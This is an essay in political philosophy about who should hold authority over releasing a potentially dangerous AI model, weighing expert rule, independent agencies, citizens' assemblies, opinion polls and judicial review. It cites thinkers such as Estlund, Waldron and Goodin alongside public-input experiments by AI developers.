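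Field also found that the people least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least worried. Studying the arguments may help people see the danger, or people who already fear AI may be more likely to study them. A single survey can't separate these explanations, and this one was small. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and at most ten or so respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme.

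In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff objects to expert rule on the grounds that experts can be hard to recognize. Obeying an expert helps you only if identifying her and following her instructions is easier than judging the matter yourself. He argues that citizens in a diverse society will often find it no easier, or will have good reason to trust different experts, so no expert would have general authority over all of them. The objection is weaker where people can check results, as they can with tests of safeguards, because even suspicious outsiders have a reason to trust a tester who repeatedly finds flaws that others missed.

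Financial interests make it even harder to recognize experts. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and may own shares that would rise in value after a successful release. Others depend on a developer for research grants, consulting fees or access to its models. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier round of the institute's survey, 57 were industry professionals.

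Medicine has better evidence on the effect of such ties than AI does. Andreas Lundh and colleagues' *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those with industry sponsors reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than the others. Sponsors could produce this difference without falsifying anything, by choosing a weak comparison treatment or leaving disappointing results unpublished. A developer that decides which tests outsiders may run on its model, and which results they may publish, has similar opportunities.

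There is much less evidence on AI experts. In Field's survey, industry staff were slightly more inclined than academics to think the risks overstated, but the survey included at most about 18 people from industry, so the 0.3-point gap could easily be chance. Amodei's 25% estimate shows that a large financial interest doesn't always produce a low estimate in public. Not all the incentives favour release, either. A safety researcher paid by donors worried about catastrophe may lose funding if the danger turns out to be small, and a developer may benefit when people believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous.

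Plato forbade the guardians of his ideal city to own land, houses or gold, so that they would have nothing to gain from ruling badly. Modern institutions use milder rules. The US Federal Reserve, for example, barred its senior officials from buying individual shares after the trades of two regional bank presidents came to light in 2021. A similar ban for people who decide on AI releases would remove their direct stake in the outcome, but they might still hope for a job at the developer later. Disclosing a financial tie helps outsiders spot a possible bias but doesn't show how strong it is.

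### Estlund's objection and Brennan's reply

David Estlund, a philosopher who defends democracy, would deny that the best judges of AI risk should rule, even if everyone could identify them. He accepts that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know more of the better ones. But he calls the step from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that a doctor's right to treat you comes mainly from your consent, not from her expertise.

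In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), on the website Cato Unbound, Estlund rejects the principle that whoever actually knows best may make the law. Under that principle, Catholics would have the right to rule if Catholicism were true, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was. The principle is no better when applied to economists, and it wouldn't be if applied to AI safety researchers.

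Estlund argues that power needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. These include a wide range of reasonable opinions, many of them mistaken, but exclude the crazy and the vicious. A racist who thinks his own race should rule cannot defeat a justification by rejecting it. Estlund doubts that any way of singling out political experts could pass this test. Even if one group measurably knows more, a reasonable person can suspect that its members share a hidden bias that outweighs their knowledge. The suspicion need not be correct. With AI, someone could reasonably worry that people become safety researchers because they already believe AI is dangerous, or join developers because they already believe it isn't.

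Brennan replies that he never claimed experts should be bosses. His principle only disqualifies people who are incompetent or unreasonable, and leaves open who should rule, if anyone. This works well enough for elections, where removing the worst-informed voters would leave millions of others, but less well in the release case, where someone has to decide and there are few candidates. If the poll's respondents are disqualified because they haven't seen the tests, and the chief executive because of her financial interest, only the safety team is left. The result is the same as if Brennan had given the team power for its expertise, so it needs the justification Estlund demands.

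Brennan also replies that existing democracies themselves fail Estlund's test. A voting age of 18 excludes some well-informed 17-year-olds and admits many ignorant adults, and reasonable people object to where the line falls. Most of us regard this as a minor injustice. Brennan argues that a good voter exam would be about equally unjust, whereas letting incompetent voters decide is more like enforcing the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence. Mulligan goes further and argues that Estlund's requirement would rule out every plausible form of government. In a 2006 exchange with Estlund on Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan argued more bluntly that "because I know best" is, if true, a better answer than "because there are more of us".

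These replies show that a perfect standard of acceptability doesn't help in choosing between flawed institutions, but they don't establish that expert rule is the less flawed one. Brennan concedes that nobody knows how well voter exams would work, and that parties and interest groups would try to capture them. The risk of capture would be greater with AI releases, because a few companies with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong incentive to influence who qualifies as an expert.

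Estlund's objection also has a limit, since he wrote in *On Bosses* (2006) that bosses can sometimes be legitimate. A developer that has promised to abide by its safety team's findings has made the team its boss on safety questions. But if a panel of experts overrode a commitment and allowed a release, strangers who had promised nothing would bear the risk, and they could fairly ask, as Estlund does, what makes the experts boss.

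### How much evidence is enough

Defenders of expert authority often argue that experts need only settle the facts, and that others can make the value judgements. Richard Rudner challenged this division in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles was stamped correctly. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

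A simple calculation shows what this means for the release case. Let *p* be the probability that the safeguards are inadequate. Let *R* be the harm from releasing the model if they are, and *D* the harm from delaying it if they are not. Releasing the model has the lower expected harm only if

*p* × *R* < (1 − *p*) × *D*, which means *p* < *D* / (*D* + *R*).

Suppose the safety team and the chief executive have the same data and agree that *p* is 5%. The chief executive thinks a wrongful release would be 9 times as bad as a wrongful delay, so she will accept any probability below 10% and considers the evidence good enough. The safety team thinks it would be 99 times as bad, so its limit is 1% and it considers the evidence insufficient. Their reports would read like a disagreement about the facts, even though they disagree only about how bad a wrongful release would be.

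The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and let others choose what to do. In the release case, the team would report only its 5%. This would be an improvement because it would expose the disagreement about *R* and *D*. But Rudner had already pointed out that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence.

Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such choices begin well before anyone calculates a probability. In research on the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. A pathologist worried about missing a carcinogen would have reason to count the borderline slides as cancerous, and one worried about needless regulation would have reason not to. AI testers face the same problem when they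 decide whether a model's half-useful answer to a question about pathogens counts as meaningful help.

Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence scientists demand but must not replace evidence. For example, a tester may ask for another month of attacks on the safeguards because thousands of lives could depend on them, but may not record a failure that never happened.

When a safety team declares the evidence insufficient, it is also judging how much danger is tolerable. A body with legitimate authority could reduce this problem by setting the tolerance before testing begins. Anthropic's 2025 rule of treating a model as over the threshold when in doubt partly did this, but the company chose the rule itself.

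### Delegating a bounded task

A more modest argument for expert power avoids much of this trouble. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, defend letting elected bodies delegate limited tasks to independent agencies. An agency's right to decide comes from the legislature, which can change or withdraw it, so the argument does not assume that experts may rule because they know more.

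A major reason to make such agencies independent, according to Majone, is that elected politicians struggle to keep long-term promises. The standard example is inflation. If businesses and unions believe a government's promise to keep inflation low, they set prices and wages accordingly. The government can then boost employment for a while by cutting interest rates, which is especially tempting before an election. But businesses and unions expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs. The promise is more believable if an independent central bank sets interest rates. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and since 1997 a committee at the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it.

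The same temptation applies to safety commitments. A developer can easily promise restraint before a model exists, but keeping that promise is much harder once the model is ready to sell. A government may also support strict limits until it wants a dangerous model for its own use. An agency that gains nothing from the model's release could make either promise more credible.

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker argues that legislatures should delegate to an independent agency only under certain conditions, which include the following:

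- The legislature can state a clear goal and monitor whether the agency achieves it.
- Society has largely settled what it wants in this area.
- Politicians would otherwise find it hard to stick to the policy.
- The agency's tools can be expected to work, and enough experts outside the agency can criticise how it uses them.
- The agency will not have to make major choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.

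Central banks meet these conditions fairly well, although changes in interest rates do shift money between savers and borrowers. An agency with power over AI releases would clearly meet the condition about broken promises but would have more trouble with the others. Statisticians publish an inflation figure every month, but no one can measure the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe. The agency would also lack settled tests, as Anthropic admits it does. Weighing a small chance of mass death against faster medical research is the kind of choice Tucker reserves for elected politicians.

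Giving the agency a narrower task would fit his conditions better. The legislature could decide how much risk the public should bear and how strong the evidence must be, and the agency could decide whether a particular model's safeguards meet that standard. In the release case, the agency could rule on the dispute between the safety team and the chief executive about the tests. But it could not accept weaker safeguards in exchange for the medical benefits unless the legislature had already allowed that.

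Delegation also allows for an override that everyone can see. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can by order give the Bank directions on monetary policy if the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require it. The Treasury must consult the governor and put the order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. A law on AI releases could give ministers a similar power to relax a safety requirement in an emergency, but not secretly or indefinitely.

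## The case for letting the public decide

Even if a legislature leaves release decisions to an expert agency, somebody has to decide how much danger the public should bear. Supporters of democratic control think this decision belongs to the people who will bear the danger, or to representatives they can remove. They argue, first, that a shared decision treats people as equals only if each has a say, and second, that large or diverse groups judge better than small groups of experts. Only the first argument can succeed if the public often makes mistakes.

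Both arguments are for giving the public a say over AI, which is different from making AI widely available, although companies often call that democratising it. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish between democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance, and point out that these can conflict. For example, few people would gain much from using an AI tool for discovering drugs, but someone could use it to design chemical weapons. A public that controlled the tool might restrict it to selected researchers and still share the medicines widely. So if the chief executive in the release case puts her model on sale to everyone, she gives the public access but no say in whether to release it.

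### An equal say in a shared decision

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the "circumstances of politics", in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. The release case fits this description because either decision also affects the people who opposed it. Selling the model exposes opponents of the release to the same danger from an engineered pathogen as its supporters, while holding it back makes patients who wanted faster medical research wait along with everyone else. Waldron argues that majority voting respects people on both sides because it gives each person's opinion as much weight as possible without giving anyone else's less.

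Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals, and that an equal vote lets even the losing side see this. He thinks a well-meaning ruler who tries to give everyone's interests equal weight without asking them falls short, because people have different interests, tend to see the world in ways that suit their own, and disagree about what justice requires. An AI company's chief executive may sincerely try to be fair to everyone and still give too much weight to the concerns she understands best, and its safety team may do the same when it decides how much risk is tolerable. People outside the company have no way to see that either has treated them as equals, and some reason to doubt it.

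Estlund objects that if fairness were all that mattered, we could toss a coin. A coin toss gives both sides an equal chance, but almost nobody would use one to decide on a release that might kill thousands of people. Defenders of the equality argument can answer that a vote, unlike a coin toss, depends on people's judgement. This is a good answer, but it implies that part of a vote's value lies in the voters' judgement, so it matters whether they judge well.

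People can have an equal say through elected representatives, without a referendum on every model. Stone and Mittelstadt define equal influence as everyone having the same capacity to affect a decision, and they accept representatives if voters can choose them in fair elections, judge them on clear policies and contest what they do. Legislators can also leave technical matters to specialists. For example, they authorise insurers to sell policies, and they set rules on capital and discrimination, but insurers calculate the premiums. Wealthy people have more influence than others in every real democracy, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

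Equal votes are easiest to defend when people have roughly equal stakes. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power should be proportional to what each person stands to gain or lose. By that standard, people with untreatable diseases might deserve more influence over the release than healthy people. People in countries with weak health systems might also deserve more, because they would suffer most in an epidemic, yet they usually have no vote where the developer is based.

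### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for the accuracy of large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose *n* people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person has the same probability *p* of being right, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

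*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If *p* is above one half, *P* rises towards 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, *P* falls towards zero.

Take five experts who are each right 80% of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 20.5%, that exactly four are right 41.0%, and that all five are right 32.8%. These add up to about 94%, so the panel does much better than any of its members. The same formula gives these results for larger groups:

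| Voters | Each is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 94% |
| 1,001 | 52% | 90% |
| 10,001 | 52% | more than 99.9% |
| 1,001 | 48% | 10% |

A large crowd of people who barely beat a coin toss can therefore outperform a small panel of good experts. But if individual accuracy falls from 52% to 48%, the majority in a crowd of 1,001 goes from usually right to usually wrong. Nobody knows whether members of the public would be right more or less than half the time on a question such as whether a model's safeguards work. People who have not seen the tests might do no better than chance, and a popular misconception could make them do worse.

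Independence is even harder to achieve, because voters get much of their information from the same places. Suppose that in four disputes out of five, the news coverage is accurate and each voter has a 55% chance of being right. In the fifth, a misleading company statement reaches everyone and lowers that chance to 40%. Each voter is still right 52% of the time on average. If voters erred independently at that rate, a majority of 1,001 would be right about 90% of the time. Here it is right only about 80% of the time, because it is almost always right in the first four disputes and almost always wrong in the fifth. A million voters would do no better, since the same statement would mislead them too.

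Experts share sources of error too. Suppose all five rely on the same faulty test in one case out of ten and get that case wrong, but each is right often enough in the other cases to average 80% overall. The panel's accuracy falls from 94% to about 89%, and a larger panel could never exceed 90%. Adding an expert who uses a different test would help more than adding ten who use the same one.

The theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer, so it applies better to whether the safeguards work than to how much danger is acceptable. The equality argument is stronger on the second question.

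### Diversity and ability

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that groups can also judge well because their members think differently. She draws on a computer simulation by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) in which problem solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver had three step sizes, between 1 and 12, and moved forward whenever a step led to a higher value. In a team, each solver started where the last had got stuck. Teams of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged about 94.5 out of 100, compared with 92.6 for teams of the ten that had done best alone. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

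Landemore infers that a democracy should include everyone in its deliberations, since nobody can tell in advance whose perspective will matter. This is plausible for spotting dangers. A nurse might notice that a model gives convincing but harmful advice about a drug, and a teacher might see how pupils would misuse the model, where a safety team of engineers would miss both.

Hong and Page's result depends on conditions that elections rarely meet. All their solvers had some competence and could recognise a better solution. In politics, people often disagree about which outcome is better. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem Hong and Page published with their simulation is trivial and does not support their broader claims about diversity. Shared errors also weaken the argument, because people who think very differently will still go wrong if they start from the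 same false test report. In the release case, the simulation supports letting many kinds of people attack the safeguards more than it supports letting the public vote on whether the safeguards work.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

Some defenders of democracy think the public already has enough ways to take part. Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections:

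- Calls for participation have weak foundations, because AI creates no new need for democratic legitimacy.
- Participation duplicates the work of existing institutions.
- It takes a lot of time and money, which leads to injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it.

Himmelreich would instead make the agencies and officials who carry out public decisions more democratic.

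Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, explain that the first objection rests on Himmelreich's claim that AI never has pervasive effects on people's lives by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant power. Himmelreich accepts that power needs democratic legitimacy if it is coercive or has such effects. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social media companies could not affect people's lives so much without their algorithms. The objection also conflicts with Stone and Mittelstadt's view that any new power over people needs fresh authorisation. Himmelreich's claim fits a government that automates its benefits office better than a developer whose model might help a stranger make a pathogen, because that danger does not come from an institution that voters have already authorised.

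The second objection is stronger. If a legislature has already set the conditions for releasing a model, an assembly convened by the company could produce a second, conflicting public verdict. But laws leave some questions undecided. Wielinga and Buijsman imagine a law that permits generative AI only if its output carries a watermark. Such a law would not mean that the public had decided to let companies replace translators with AI. Similarly, a law that requires a developer to publish a safety framework doesn't settle how much risk the developer should accept. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, argue that companies also need their own democratic processes because they know more about their models than governments do, can act faster, and create risks that cross borders. Speed and knowledge are good reasons for a company to consult people early, but weaker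 reasons to bypass a legislature that is able to act.

Himmelreich points out that the most marginalised people have the least time, money and freedom to organise, which distorts any process that depends on their participation. Wielinga and Buijsman agree that participation can exploit people, for instance when a company uses their unpaid insights to make its product more profitable. They suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern AI instead of designing it, since governing gives them control and demands less specialised work. They also think Himmelreich is too quick to dismiss participation as a remedy for injustice, because a process that gave oppressed groups real influence would probably reduce discrimination. But they think majority voting alone would not be enough, since the majority could still ignore those groups.

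Their main argument, though, is that being heard matters even if it doesn't improve the result. They cite an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. The participants may have valued being consulted, or may have discovered that they couldn't improve on the algorithm's division. Either way, the experiment measured whether people thought the process was fair, and a company could make people think so without giving them any power.

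In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common arguments against democratising AI are misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

### Citizens' assemblies and Lafont's objection

A citizens' assembly seems to avoid many of these problems. Organisers choose a few dozen or a few hundred people by lottery, adjust the group to resemble the population, pay them, and give them time to question experts and deliberate. In the release case, an assembly could hear from the safety team and the chief executive, which the poll's respondents could not do.

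The philosopher Cristina Lafont supports such assemblies as advisers but objects to letting them decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that this would require everyone else to defer blindly to a small group. The members resemble the public at first, but they learn and change their minds, so their final opinions may differ from those of the people they are supposed to represent. Someone who did not take part can't know whether she would have ended up in the assembly's majority or its minority, and she can't vote the members out. Lafont thinks the way to improve public decisions is to persuade the public, and an assembly that decides in its place does so without persuading it.

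Defenders can reply that elected governments also make decisions most citizens have not studied. But voters can remove a government, and parties must defend their record between elections, whereas an assembly usually disbands after it reports. Lafont's objection is especially serious for an override that relaxes a safety commitment, because it would expose millions of people to a danger that a few dozen strangers had come to accept.

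Ireland used an assembly without giving it the final decision. Its Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, with 99 members of the public and a judge, recommended legalising abortion. The government then held a referendum, in which 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Voters could study the assembly's reasons and reject them. A referendum on each AI model would be far too slow, but a legislature could ask an assembly to recommend a standard for all models and then vote on it.

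### What companies and governments have tried

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to take part in technology decisions, asked Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 people took part, chosen to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. They voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform, and each had to cast at least 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before adding a proposal. They contributed 1,127 proposals and cast 38,252 votes.

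The organisers removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. The software divided participants into two groups with differing opinions, and the organisers scored each statement by multiplying its estimated approval rates in the two groups. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would have scored 0.72, just below the effective cutoff of 0.723. The organisers chose this cutoff so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

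Anthropic then trained two small models, one on the public's principles and one on its own. Anthropic's online account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that the two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, such as disability and physical appearance. The experiment suggests that a company can use public input without making its model worse.

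It was much less of a test of public control. The organisers admitted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had been confused and strayed off topic. This was a very mild version of Brennan's competence requirement, and it excluded many people whom the technology might affect. The organisers also removed a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records, under rules that excluded demands they considered technically infeasible and statements about a product's capabilities. Participants could therefore influence how a chatbot talks but not who may use it or whether the company should release it. Anthropic did not commit to adopting the results, though Ovadya and colleagues report that it used one of the clauses to train a model it later released.

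OpenAI's grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design and test ways of consulting the public. The teams chose their own participants and methods, which included online deliberation and video discussions. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, interviewed some of the teams and identified six assumptions behind the programme: that participation should be scalable, concern a single model, take a single form, produce abstract principles, reach consensus and involve a representative public. Abstract principles make consensus easier because they omit the specifics people disagree about. Nearly everyone would agree that a model's safeguards should be adequate, but many would disagree about whether safeguards that fail in 12 out of 200 attacks are adequate. The grants did not oblige OpenAI to adopt anything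 the teams produced.

A separate pilot was more closely tied to release decisions. In June 2023, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to rank their concerns about AI. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the ranking would "inform model evaluations and release criteria", but the company did not promise to hold back a model because of it. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had also asked more than 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave, and had changed parts of its published rules in response, though the company again chose which changes to make.

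Governments have held a few citizens' assemblies on AI. During its presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss European AI policy. Their report had nine main messages, which neither the government nor any company had to follow. In Britain, a People's Panel of 11 randomly selected members followed events around the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and made non-binding recommendations to government, industry and others. These assemblies show that ordinary people can discuss AI policy productively after a few days of preparation, but neither group had to decide on a particular model under commercial pressure and a deadline.

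### How much power to hand over

A company can call almost any survey democratic, so it helps to ask how much power the participants had. Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework has six levels, modelled partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The table applies them to the release case, with an assembly as the democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does | In the release case |
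|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The chief executive decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the company | The assembly gives advice, which she interprets as she likes |
| L2 | Produces a decision that takes effect by default | The verdict stands unless the company vetoes or amends it under rules set in advance |
| L3 | Produces a binding decision | The company must follow the verdict if it is feasible and lawful |
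| L4 | Starts automatically under preset conditions and binds the company | Every model above a certain threshold goes to an assembly |
| L5 | Also governs the system itself | Public bodies decide which models go to an assembly and how it works |

In an example from Ovadya and colleagues, a company might place the decision to release a model at L2 and the rules for training its models at L4. They do not argue that releases belong at L2, and they leave open which decisions should be democratic. But they think the case for democratic control is strongest when a decision substantially affects third parties who can't easily avoid the effects. Their plausible examples include the safety thresholds that increasingly capable models must meet before release.

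At L2, the company can still relax a restriction the public wanted, but only through a procedure it announced beforehand. At L3, it loses that override. Most experiments so far have reached L1 at most, which is where Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI. They rate Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual social media posts, because those rulings are regular and binding, but at L1 for its advice on general policy. Unlike the board, Meta's Community Forums were designed to represent the public, but they only advise.

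A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were uninformed or unrepresentative, or someone manipulated the process. They also ask whether a company can legally and technically bind itself. This is a difficulty for safety commitments, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause by amending its own policy. A promise to obey an assembly would be no more secure unless a contract or law prevented the company from amending it.

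### What opinion polls can and cannot show

The public and AI experts disagree more about AI's benefits than about its regulation. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares survey responses from 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, most of them collected in the second half of 2024. The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences. Among them, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. When asked whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 58% of the public and 56% of experts said not far enough, while 21% and 28% said too far.

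In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. AI researchers seem more divided. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster, and the rest preferred the current speed. But Gallup's question mentioned safety rules and the researchers' survey did not, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

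A question's wording can also reflect the answer a pollster wants. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Few people would object to waiting for proof of safety when a question mentions no drawback. Respondents might have answered differently if the institute had asked them to accept a five-year delay in cancer treatments.

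These polls suggest that the public would tighten safety commitments more often than relax them. The poll in the release case instead found support for relaxing them. If it covered 1,000 randomly chosen people, its margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the chief executive could be fairly confident that most people wanted the release. But she would not know how many would still want it after hearing the safety team's evidence, or whether they had a particular level of danger in mind.

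Even a perfectly worded poll would not authorise the chief executive to go ahead with the release. The losing side in a vote had the same chance as the winners to influence the result, and it can try to reverse the decision at the next election. In a poll, the pollster writes the question and people outside the sample have no influence. If 60% of respondents favour the release, they can accept the risk for themselves, but they can't consent to it for the other 40%. If the chief executive thinks the public supports her, she can publish the evidence and ask the legislature to permit the release. Legislators could then question the safety team, amend her proposal or refuse it, and voters could hold them responsible for the choice.

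## When a majority may be overruled

In the release case, 60% of the people polled want the developer to sell the model. Suppose the legislature agreed and passed a law permitting the sale. A court or regulator might still want to block the release because it would violate the rights of the people it harmed, harm people who had no vote, or break an earlier commitment by the country or the developer. Each of these can justify overruling a majority in some circumstances, but each faces a serious objection, and it also matters which group of people the majority is drawn from.

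### Which majority

The developer's users might vote overwhelmingly for the release, since they want the product. Employees who own shares may agree. Shareholders usually have one vote per share, so one investor with 51% of the shares can be a majority alone. A country's voters have equal votes, but an engineered pathogen would also spread to people in other countries, who have no vote.

Widening the group whose views are counted can reverse the result. Suppose the developer's country has 100 million voters, 60% of whom favour the release. The model also endangers 900 million people abroad, only 30% of whom favour it. In total, 330 million of the 1 billion people exposed are in favour, or 33%.

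What philosophers call the boundary problem is the question of who should belong to the voting group. A vote can't settle it, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. According to Gustaf Arrhenius, scholars wrote very little about the problem before Robert Dahl's work and a pioneering paper by Frederick Whelan in the 1980s.

The political theorist Robert Goodin thinks everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), he explains that countries once had good reason to give the vote only to people who lived near one another, because neighbours could be fairly certain of affecting each other often, deeply and in many ways. But distance was only ever a rough guide to who would affect whom, and globalisation has made it a worse one. An AI developer can endanger people on another continent as much as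 people across the street, so on Goodin's reasoning both should have a say.

This principle is hard to apply to a single decision because who is entitled to vote can depend on the result. Foreigners are entitled to vote on a release if it puts them at risk, but the model endangers nobody abroad if voters reject the release. Goodin concluded in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that everyone whom any possible decision might affect should have a vote, which in principle means giving almost everybody a vote on almost everything.

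Being affected doesn't always give someone a right to decide, though. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice may change all four men's lives, but it would be absurd for the five of them to vote on whom she marries. Similarly, a successful release would cost a rival AI company's shareholders money, but few people would give them a vote for that reason. Goodin accepts that some things should not be decided by vote, and argues in *Democratically Binding* that some of these limits come from democracy itself. But a release that exposes strangers to a pathogen is not a private matter like a marriage.

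Goodin proposes a higher tier of government with power only over matters that cross borders, in which each affected person has one vote. He defends equal votes because someone with little at stake in one decision will have more at stake in another, so the differences should roughly balance out. He admits that this may not work for a body with a single task, such as a water board. An international assembly that ruled only on AI releases would have the same problem, and if it weighted votes by people's stakes, everyone would have an incentive to exaggerate theirs. Goodin's argument is a reason to doubt that a national majority can decide for everyone at risk, but the higher tier he proposes doesn't exist, so there is currently no larger majority to consult.

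### Rights and Waldron's objection

A right protects a person even when most people would benefit from ignoring it. A majority may not have a healthy man killed so that surgeons can save five patients with his organs. By similar reasoning, a majority that wants faster medical research may not expose strangers to a serious risk of death to get it, and a court could strike down a law that allowed this.

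Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, objects that people who take rights seriously still disagree about what rights there are. In the release case, one person may think strangers have a right not to face the danger, and another may think patients have a right to benefit from the research. The rule that a legislature's decision should stand unless it violates rights doesn't settle the dispute, because people disagree about whether it does violate them. Somebody has to decide, and judges also vote when they disagree, so judicial review replaces a majority of elected representatives with a majority of a few unelected judges. Waldron adds that judges spend much of their effort on precedents and wording instead of the moral question. He thinks legislators can do better, and cites the British Parliament's debates in the 1960s on abortion, homosexuality and the death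 penalty.

He argues against strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute or strike it down. He has more sympathy for weaker forms. British courts, for instance, can declare that a statute conflicts with human rights but cannot set it aside. New Zealand's attorney-general must tell parliament when a bill appears to conflict with the country's Bill of Rights. A legislature could similarly require an AI safety agency to report any permitted release that it thought violated people's rights. The legislature would then vote again.

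Waldron says his argument may fail if any of four assumptions does. They hold only partly for AI releases.

| Waldron assumes | For AI releases |
|---|---|
| Democratic institutions in reasonably good order, including a legislature elected by all adults | Roughly true for citizens of a working democracy, but people abroad have no vote there |
| Independent courts in reasonably good order | Often true in the same countries, but company boards and expert panels are not courts |
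| Most people and officials are committed to individual and minority rights | Plausible among fellow citizens, less certain when foreigners bear the danger |
| People disagree about rights substantially and in good faith | True of much of the public, but developers have money at stake, and some of the dispute is about facts |

Waldron defends only laws passed by an elected legislature, and he assumes that courts can stop officials from exceeding their legal powers. So his argument does not support an override by a chief executive, a shareholder vote or a poll, or by a minister who permits a release without legal authority. It is much stronger if the legislature has debated the danger and passed a law permitting the release, at least as it applies to that country's citizens.

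Losing a vote does not by itself make anyone a victim of tyranny. Waldron distinguishes the people who win or lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake in it. He thinks we should worry when these groups coincide, as when white legislators outvote black ones to preserve white privilege. The groups mostly don't coincide on abortion and affirmative action, because women and black Americans are themselves divided on these issues. The release case is mixed. Voters in the developer's country have some reason to be careful because they would face the epidemic too. But they would also receive most of the tax revenue and perhaps the first new medicines, while many of the people at risk would receive neither.

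### People without a vote

The American legal scholar John Hart Ely defended a more limited role for courts almost three decades before Waldron's essay. Ely (1978), in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, argued that judges should keep the political process open so that the majority could govern, and ensure that the majority took minorities' interests into account, but should not impose their own view of which values matter most. He built on a footnote to a 1938 Supreme Court decision, in which Justice Stone suggested that judges might look harder at laws that obstruct political change or reflect prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities".

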